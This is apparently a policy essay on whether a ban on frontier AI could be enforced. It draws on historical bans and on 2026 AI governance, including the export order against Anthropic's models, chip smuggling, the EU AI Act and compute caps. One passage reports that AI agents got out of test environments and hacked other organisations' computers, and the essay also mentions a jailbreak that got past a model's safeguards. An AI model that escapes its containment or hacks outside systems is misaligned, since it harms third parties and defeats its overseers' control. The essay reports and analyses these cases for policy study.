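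The same thing could happen with AI if a government signed a ban, closed its private laboratories and moved the best researchers into a secret project. It would have trouble hiding the project's data centre, but might not need to, because it could say the centre was answering customers' questions. Nuclear treaties deal with a similar problem through inspections, which the Soviet Union never had to face under the Biological Weapons Convention.

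### Cloning and gene-edited babies

When scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many people expected human clones to follow. Dozens of countries made human cloning illegal, and almost thirty years later nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

The absence of human clones is weak evidence that bans on cloning worked, because the United States never passed a federal ban and no American has produced a human clone either. Cloning was also difficult and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried the same with women would have caused a great many miscarriages. Infertile couples had better options. The bans probably discouraged a few people, but there was little demand for human cloning in the first place.

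The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar rule. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 banned implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. He had used a forged ethics approval, and the authorities apparently learned of the experiment only when it became public. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

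The ban failed to stop a determined scientist with a small team, and we know about the breach mainly because he wanted to be famous. Someone who kept quiet might never have been caught, since the twins look like any other children. Still, the punishment seems to have frightened people. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he would like to edit embryos for parents, but he held back when his government would not approve it.

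This fits the modest argument in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* that a ban can slow research by making it disreputable. Such a ban would work best on scientists who care what their colleagues think. He Jiankui's colleagues condemned him almost unanimously, whereas many AI researchers work for companies that are proud of building what a ban would forbid.

### What the successful bans had in common

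| Ban | Producers | Demand | How visible a breach is | Substitutes | Did governments want the thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States | Thousands | Strong | Low | Few | Not officially, but many officials drank |
| CFCs | Few | Moderate | High, with enough air stations | Good | No |
| Bitcoin mining, China | Many | Strong when prices are high | Fairly high for big sites | Mining abroad | Beijing did not; some local officials did |
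| Opium, Afghanistan after 2022 | Very many | Strong | Very high | Poor; wheat pays much less | No |
| Biological weapons | A few states | Weak in most countries | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | The Soviet government did |
| Human cloning | Few clinics with the skill | Weak | Low | Other fertility treatment | No |

The last column matches the results best. Where the people in charge of enforcement wanted the banned thing, or profited from it, the ban was broken on a large scale, as in the Soviet Union, Xinjiang and Venezuela. The Afghan opium ban had almost everything else against it, with many growers, eager buyers and no good alternative crop, but it still worked because the rulers wanted it enforced and could see the fields. Six hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, but this one makes sense, because a simple law spares officials difficult judgements but doesn't make them willing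 to enforce it.

Good substitutes also mattered a lot. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could sell the chemicals that replaced them, so the ban cost it less than it would have cost a company with no substitute to sell. When there is a cheap legal alternative, people who break a ban usually do it to save a little money, as the Chinese foam makers probably did, and will stop once the police start investigating.

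Frontier AI training resembles CFC production in that few organisations can do it. That small number matters a great deal when a single enforcement failure could be fatal. Suppose enforcers have a 95% chance of stopping each project that tries to break the ban, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of stopping all *n* projects is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten projects, 36% for twenty and practically zero for the thousands of bootleggers who supplied Americans during Prohibition. With a 99% chance for each project, enforcers would stop all ten about 90% of the time. These numbers are made up, and the outcomes would not really be independent, since a government that protects one illegal project may well protect another.

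Demand for AI is more like demand for alcohol and Bitcoin. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, investors have put enormous sums into it, and a developer who kept going while rivals stopped could become very rich. If a ban let people keep existing models, as Scher and colleagues propose, those models would be a decent substitute for newer ones for most users, but a poor one for a general who wants a better system than the enemy's.

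A large data centre is as easy to see as a poppy field, but the activity inside it is hard to observe, as it is in a vaccine factory. A ban on building or supplying large data centres would therefore be closer to the Afghan poppy ban, while a ban on certain uses of them would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention.

AI compares worst in the last column, because the American and Chinese governments both want the most advanced AI for their armies and economies. Governments had no military use for CFCs, and the Taliban could do without poppies. The closest case seems to be the Soviet leadership's interest in biological weapons, though AI would be worth more to the American and Chinese governments than anthrax was to the Soviets.

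How much imperfect enforcement matters depends on what a ban has to achieve. Prohibition cut drinking by a third or more at first, which would count as success for a public health measure. China's ban on Bitcoin mining pushed most of the big mines out of the country in weeks. Kokotajlo, who thinks a single well-timed year of delay would make the world a good deal safer, could be content with an AI ban that worked as well as the mining ban did in its first few months. Yudkowsky could not, because the mines then reopened in Kazakhstan and Texas.

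### Which bans people remember

The choice of historical examples can decide whether bans look enforceable. Countries mostly ban things they can live without. The United States gave up germ weapons after deciding it didn't need them, and most countries that outlawed cloning had no scientists who were close to doing it. If most treaties held, that is partly because the signatories had little desire for what they gave up. A ban on frontier AI would have to work on something that powerful people want very much, and there are fewer past examples of such bans.

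Undetected cheating also makes the record look better than it is. Before the extent of cheating on either ban was known, a list of successful treaties compiled in 1985 might well have included the Biological Weapons Convention, and an observer in August 2021 could have said that China had eliminated Bitcoin mining.

The list of past bans is also somewhat biased toward failures, because spectacular failures make better stories. Many people know that Prohibition failed, but few know about the 1906 treaty against white phosphorus in matches, which had been rotting the jaws of the women who made them. Manufacturers switched to a safer chemical and the problem went away. But that ban, like the one on CFCs, had the advantage of a good substitute, so adding forgotten successes to the list may not do much to show that an AI ban could be enforced.

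A better reply for supporters of an AI ban is that no government would pass one today, so what matters is how well it would work once the major governments were frightened enough to pass it. By then they would presumably want AI much less. A president who thinks a training run could kill his own family has a strong personal reason to enforce the ban. Soviet leaders had no such reason to enforce the ban on biological weapons, because they expected their anthrax to kill other people.

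This seems right, and it makes some of the discouraging cases less relevant, but governments pass laws and sign treaties for many reasons. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention while planning to break it, and 46 of the 48 American states ratified Prohibition, including New York, which gave up enforcing it four years later. Governments might also agree to an AI ban because their voters were afraid of AI, even if their generals didn't share that fear.

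## Blunt orders and detailed rules applied to AI so far

Governments have tried both blunt and detailed measures on AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it forced two of the world's most capable AI models off the market for more than two weeks. The European Union and California have relied on more detailed laws. None of these measures banned the training of frontier models, so they are indirect evidence about such a ban, but they are closer to the subject than bans on alcohol or poppy farming.

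### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

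Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. A person close to the company said officials had given it 90 minutes, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

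The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak* for Fable, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets the model past its safeguards. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the jailbreak with officials on the day of the order.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the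 technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But almost six weeks after the order, Rasser wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that it was still unclear what the technical details of the accusation were and whether any third party had checked them.

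People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had also tested Fable before its release and approved it for launch only days earlier. CEPA, a think tank, says that both the United States and Britain reviewed the model. If the Financial Times report is correct, the head of the department effectively shut Fable down within about a week of another part of the department approving it.

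The order was blunt, but officials still needed expertise to decide whether to issue it. They had to know whether this jailbreak was worse than the ones people find in every model, and Anthropic admits that the industry had no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is. So they had to decide whether to believe Amazon or Anthropic.

### Turning the models back on

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

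In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to help its testers, and computing power for their research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

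The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding.

One letter shut the models down, but lifting the order took 18 days of technical negotiation. Officials had to decide when the safeguards were good enough, as a licensing agency would. Somebody would have to make the same kind of judgement to end a shutdown of frontier AI.

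### Who the order hit

Officials were apparently worried about foreign hackers and spies. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that his letter covered every foreign national. Allied governments lost access, as did the companies that had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

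The order also did not cover OpenAI's existing models, although they had shown comparable abilities. Many people suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and was already fighting the government in court over the consequences. The administration said the order was unrelated to that dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who found it "cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from using American models.

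In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two members of Congress from each party asked Lutnick whether his department had tested all models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who would decide.

The order's legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.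 The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful. A ban passed by Congress would have a stronger legal basis.

The case is some evidence against Kokotajlo's guess that a plain pause would be harder to capture than nuanced rules. Rasser argues that the government is already captured if private corporate claims can determine what it does. Amazon may not have meant to harm Anthropic, and Jassy reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general. But anyone who did want to harm a competitor could try the same thing.

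Lutnick's letter was easy to understand and obey, but he could choose which company to send it to. An official would not have that choice under a compute cap.

### A request to OpenAI

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which it was about to release, to a few approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed and launched the model the next day for about 20 companies. But it objected to the arrangement and said this sort of process should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

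CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing and ruled out any mandatory licence.

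For a few weeks, the United States had something very like a licensing system, although no law had created it. Officials decided case by case who could use a model and when. CAISI had only about 30 employees but had carried out more than 40 evaluations of AI models. This fits the suggestion that licensing needs a small expert office more than a large bureaucracy, although Rasser thinks CAISI is far too small for the job.

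The request to OpenAI did much less damage than the order to Anthropic. Nobody lost a product they were already using, and the delay lasted 13 days. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a polite request may have been enough because everyone knew officials could issue another order.

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

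### Releasing a model and training one

Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, compared the order with the pause that safety researchers had wanted for years. He wrote that applying the same rule to every laboratory would make building frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal, because so many of the people who work on them are foreign. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. A smaller share would lose access, because citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the regulations.

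The order restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not stop development, because it did not forbid Anthropic from training another. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about extinction, since a dangerous AI might do harm inside the laboratory that built it, before any customer uses it.

Anthropic was also an especially easy target. It ran the models on computers it controlled or rented, so it could turn them off centrally. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and it had said openly that the government should be able to block unsafe models. A Chinese laboratory, or an American one that had already published its model for anyone to download, could not have complied in the same way.

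Customers could also switch to other models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could run on their own hardware, the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. They think the timing was deliberate. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, but it clearly saw a chance to win customers. A longer American ban would have given competitors a larger opportunity.

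### Four years of chip controls

Chip controls are a better test of whether a prohibition lasts. The first version, in October 2022, looked fairly blunt. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to send China any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

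Nvidia then sold China the A800, essentially the same chip with communication slowed to 400. The rules have become more complicated ever since.

| Date | Change in the American rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips above limits for speed and communication | Nvidia sold the A800 |
| October 2023 | New tests that covered the A800 | Nvidia designed the slower H20; smuggling became more profitable |
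| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 as well | Smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips by July, according to the Financial Times |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | China restricted imports of the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 | Officials could approve up to a million chips |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Too early to know |

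The January 2026 rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case decisions. An exporter must show that the buyer checks its own customers, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that sales to China will stay below half of the product's American sales. The estimate of a million chips comes from IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

The government made these changes for different reasons. It tightened the rules in 2023 because Nvidia had designed a chip to fit just under the limit. In January 2026 it wanted to sell chips that the old rule would have kept out of China. A government that wanted no advanced chips in China would not have needed the January rule, so these changes don't show that every simple ban turns into a complicated one.

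### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, taken from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false cases and undetected ones. It also estimated how many dealers in China sold smuggled chips and how much each sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The biggest uncertainty in the first method is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but thought the true share could be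 anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Many dealers made little effort to hide, since selling these chips is legal inside China. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for them on three Chinese marketplaces. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

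American prosecutors have brought some large cases. In March 2026 they announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and accused him of running a scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. According to Epoch, the indictment explicitly states that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. The arrest came almost a year later, too late to prevent the use of those servers.

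The controls probably still reduced China's computing power. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's stock and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power, smuggled chips included. Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more chips if they could. That much smuggling may be tolerable for a policy meant to keep China behind the United States.

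Smuggling on this scale would not be tolerable under a ban on frontier training. A large training run might need ten thousand H100s, only 1.5% of the estimated 660,000, so a smuggling network could lose most of its shipments and still supply a forbidden project.

Supporters of a worldwide ban can fairly reply that the American export controls were never designed to work as one. Nvidia kept producing millions of chips, and anyone in Malaysia could buy them legally. If factories stopped making the chips, there would be fewer to smuggle, and if China joined the ban, its police would also look for the dealers.

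### Using the chips without importing them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually avoid smuggling chips into China by renting them in another country. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with data on hard drives, intending to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home (Fortune 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal).

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce it, officials must find out who is renting the machines and how much they use. Customers can hide behind shell companies, and tracing the owners of those companies takes much more work than counting chips at customs. ChinaTalk's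 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that customer checks are necessary even to enforce the older rules.

Some evidence suggests that the new rule matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips.

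Graylin and Rosenwasser think the whole policy failed, because Chinese models caught up while the controls were in force. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese models now account for roughly 61% of usage among the most popular models. That figure partly reflects low prices, and we can't infer from it how far ahead China would be with unlimited chips. Moonshot's reported worries suggest the shortage was slowing it down.

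### Europe's long rulebook

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, includes both bans and detailed duties. The bans took effect first, in February 2025. One outlaws AI that uses manipulative techniques or exploits people's age-related vulnerabilities. This ban is not blunt, because somebody has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation.

The most detailed part of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies were supposed to start following these rules in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into certain products, but the technical standards they needed were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.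 This supports the view that governments struggle with rules that require extensive expert work.

The Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have gone better. Since August 2025 their developers have had to assess serious risks, test their models for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

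The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' computers. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, neither Europe's detailed rules nor Lutnick's letter covers what a model does before its release.

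The Commission is pursuing a more alarming problem than the one that led to the Fable order. An AI that hacks real companies during a test is much closer to what Yudkowsky fears than an AI that explains a software flaw when someone words the request the right way.

China also examines models individually. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and that companies had registered more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. So a government can review many models without stopping the industry. But the Chinese assessments largely concern forbidden content, which Chinese officials have policed for decades, so they are weak evidence that officials could recognise a model that was dangerous in a new way.

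### California's narrow law

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ FLOP. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state (usually within 15 days), and not punish employees who warn of such dangers.

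SB 53 requires very little expertise from the state because no official has to decide whether a model is safe. It is close to Kokotajlo's minimal proposal for public reporting. It also survived the lobbying that helped defeat the earlier bill. Legislators in New York and Illinois have since passed bills in the same area.

A company can fully obey SB 53 and still build something lethal. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law might help indirectly, by giving officials and the public an early warning that they could use to justify stronger measures.

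### Whether the blunt measures did better

Blunt measures were much faster in one respect. Anthropic shut off two models within hours of receiving a letter, while the AI Act had been law for 28 months by the time of the reported plan to investigate. Detailed rules can't explain all of the EU's slowness, though, because SB 53 is also detailed and took effect about three months after Newsom signed it.

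The Fable order and the chip controls were both fairly blunt, but the Fable order was fully obeyed, while hundreds of thousands of chips got past the controls. The difference seems to come from who had to obey. Lutnick needed one well-known American company to turn off a service on its own machines, whereas the chip controls depended on every reseller and data-centre owner between Nvidia and China. A ban on frontier training would probably work quickly against the big American laboratories, for the same reasons the Fable order did, but much less well against anyone abroad who could get ten thousand chips.

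The blunt measures were no better targeted than the detailed ones. The Fable order, prompted by fears about hostile spies, kept British security teams from using a model while models with similar abilities stayed on sale. Someone who thinks all frontier AI should stop might accept that harm, but should still be concerned that the government chose its target based on what another company said and then changed its mind in 18 days.

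This record gives moderate support to the mildest version of the argument, that governments find a blunt measure easier to impose than a detailed one. It gives much less support to the idea that they can keep a blunt measure in place or do without experts. A fixed limit on training compute might avoid some of these problems, because enforcing it would not require anyone to judge a jailbreak. Existing AI laws mostly use numerical thresholds to determine who must file a report or undergo a review, and no major government has yet barred a company from training a model above a certain size.

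## Whether the line of an AI ban can stay simple

A government that banned dangerous AI would have to write down exactly what people may not do. It could choose from at least seven rules, and an inspector's job would be very different depending on the choice.

| What the law forbids | What an inspector would check | What it catches needlessly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that could cause extinction | Expert opinions about the danger | Whatever a nervous official suspects | Any system whose danger nobody can prove |
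| AI with a named ability, such as copying itself | Results of tests on the model | Harmless models that pass the test | Abilities the testers fail to bring out |
| Training above a number of operations | Chips, running time and training records | Large models for harmless purposes | Smaller runs that use better methods |
| Owning more than a few unmonitored AI chips | The chips | Universities, small firms and hobbyists | Small runs that use better methods |
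| Building data centres | Building sites and power lines | Ordinary online services | Existing centres and foreign ones |
| Research into more capable AI | Papers, code and experiments | Work on making AI cheaper or safer | Work that nobody publishes |
| Frontier development by large companies | Company accounts | Those companies' harmless AI projects | Small firms and governments |

The first two are closest to what people fear and would be the hardest for an inspector to check. Chips and buildings are much easier to check, but plenty of harmless work needs them too.

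### Banning an outcome or an ability

A law could forbid any AI that might cause human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, argues that such a law could not take effect until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. That is a little too strong, because police can stop a dangerous driver before anyone gets hurt. But most people know roughly what dangerous driving looks like. To stop a training run under this law, a court would have to decide how likely the model was to kill everyone, and AI researchers have disagreed about that for years.

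The lawyer who wrote the post also considers the reply that courts work with vague ideas all the time, as when a jury decides whether a killer meant to kill, but answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial. Companies with good advisers can also exploit vague limits. By the lawyer's rough guess, multinationals legally get perhaps 80% of the benefit of tax evasion, and an AI ban that companies avoided to the same degree would be useless. The lawyer expects legislators to copy the EU's AI Act, whose bans stop companies from selling or using certain systems but not from building them.

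The post instead proposes banning specific precursors of a dangerous system and punishing anyone who crosses the line, whatever they intended. American export law already works this way for people who supply restricted software without a licence. The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, which uses exact quantities: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the post offers only illustrations, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help or to systematically deceive people.

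The nuclear figures seem much more like a compute cap than a list of abilities. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and physics determines roughly how much of it a bomb needs, so the figure of 8 kg has lasted for decades. Testers can't measure deceptiveness this way, because a model that shows no sign of it may be either harmless or very deceptive. Yet the lawyer regards compute caps as the crude measure that policymakers will fall back on if nobody offers a better one, and expects company lawyers to find ways around them.

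Another problem with banning abilities is that nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has trained it, so a developer could break the law by accident. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that dangerous properties will probably appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that experts still disagree about which properties matter. For Yudkowsky, a rule that applies only once the model has the ability would come too late.

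In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a compromise between limits on ability and limits on compute. Laboratories would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer teaches it to do particular jobs. No laboratory would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in training methods, so nobody would have to revise a limit just because a new method achieved better predictions with less compute. Developers can also forecast a large model's loss before they train it.

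In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss is unaffected by the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay at the permitted loss and still make a model much more capable. Pachocki was proposing limits for laboratories to adopt themselves. To enforce them, a government inspector would need access to the model and to some text that its developer had not trained it on, and somebody would still have to judge whether a laboratory understood its models well enough to continue.

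### Which operations count

A compute cap used to be simpler to apply, because about 99% of training compute went into pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which relied much more on reinforcement learning, and by mid-2025 observers estimated that the later stages of training used 10–20% of training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

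The o1 models also gave better answers when they ran for longer. The same model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much compute its user uses to run it, and a cap on training doesn't limit that compute.

Someone must also decide which operations to count. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the repeated operations could be counted once or twice. Many developers train models on text that other models wrote, and the computation used to write that text could be counted or left out. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such puzzles, and they expect companies to exploit the answers to stay just under the limit. Regulators would then have to audit how laboratories train their models, which is the kind of expert work a blunt ban is supposed to avoid.

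But a ban could settle most of these questions by counting everything. Whether a failed experiment counts, for example, matters much less to a government that is willing to ban some harmless models than to a regulator who wants to spare them. The hardest case is a model that keeps learning while people use it. If every operation it performed for a customer counted as training, any popular chatbot of this kind would eventually become illegal, but if none did, a developer could evade the ban by classifying a training run as customer use.

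### Eight chips and better methods

Eight H100s, the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second if they run at 40% of their theoretical speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take

10²⁶ / (3.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 990 years

That looks very safe, but it depends on how fast training methods improve. To estimate this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that a model's score *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

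*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures how good the training methods are. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of

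e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, eight H100s could reach the same capability after about 4.6 years of computing if they started three years from now, or after nine months if they started four years from now.

The factor of six is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of 3, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives a doubling every 16 months, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. The table shows how long it would take at each rate for the 990 years to fall to one.

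| Yearly improvement | Where the rate comes from | Wait until eight H100s need only a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Reason Foundation | 13 years |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.9 years |

These estimates of the wait could be too long, because they assume the owner trains a model from scratch. Someone who started with a model a company had already published would need much less computation.

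They may also be too short. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to train the largest models by the usual methods. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods help equally at every scale, but many do not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times more efficient. Eight H100s running for 4.6 years would perform fewer than 5 × 10²³ operations, so their owner might gain less from new methods than a large company would.

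The most important assumption is that research continues at its present speed. A ban would close many of the laboratories doing this research, or take away the chips they use for experiments. If progress went half as fast, every wait in the table would double. The eight-chip limit would last the thirty years that Yudkowsky thinks safety research may need only if methods improved by no more than about 26% a year (990^(1/30) ≈ 1.26). That is far slower than any of the estimates, and nobody knows whether a ban would slow research that much.

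Better methods would also give a government more places to watch. To finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s today. If methods became six times as efficient each year, 150 would be enough for the same result after three years, and 25 after four. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, governments must either monitor more and more hardware or monitor a lot of it from the start; Yudkowsky and Soares chose the second option.

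### How much compute a frontier model uses

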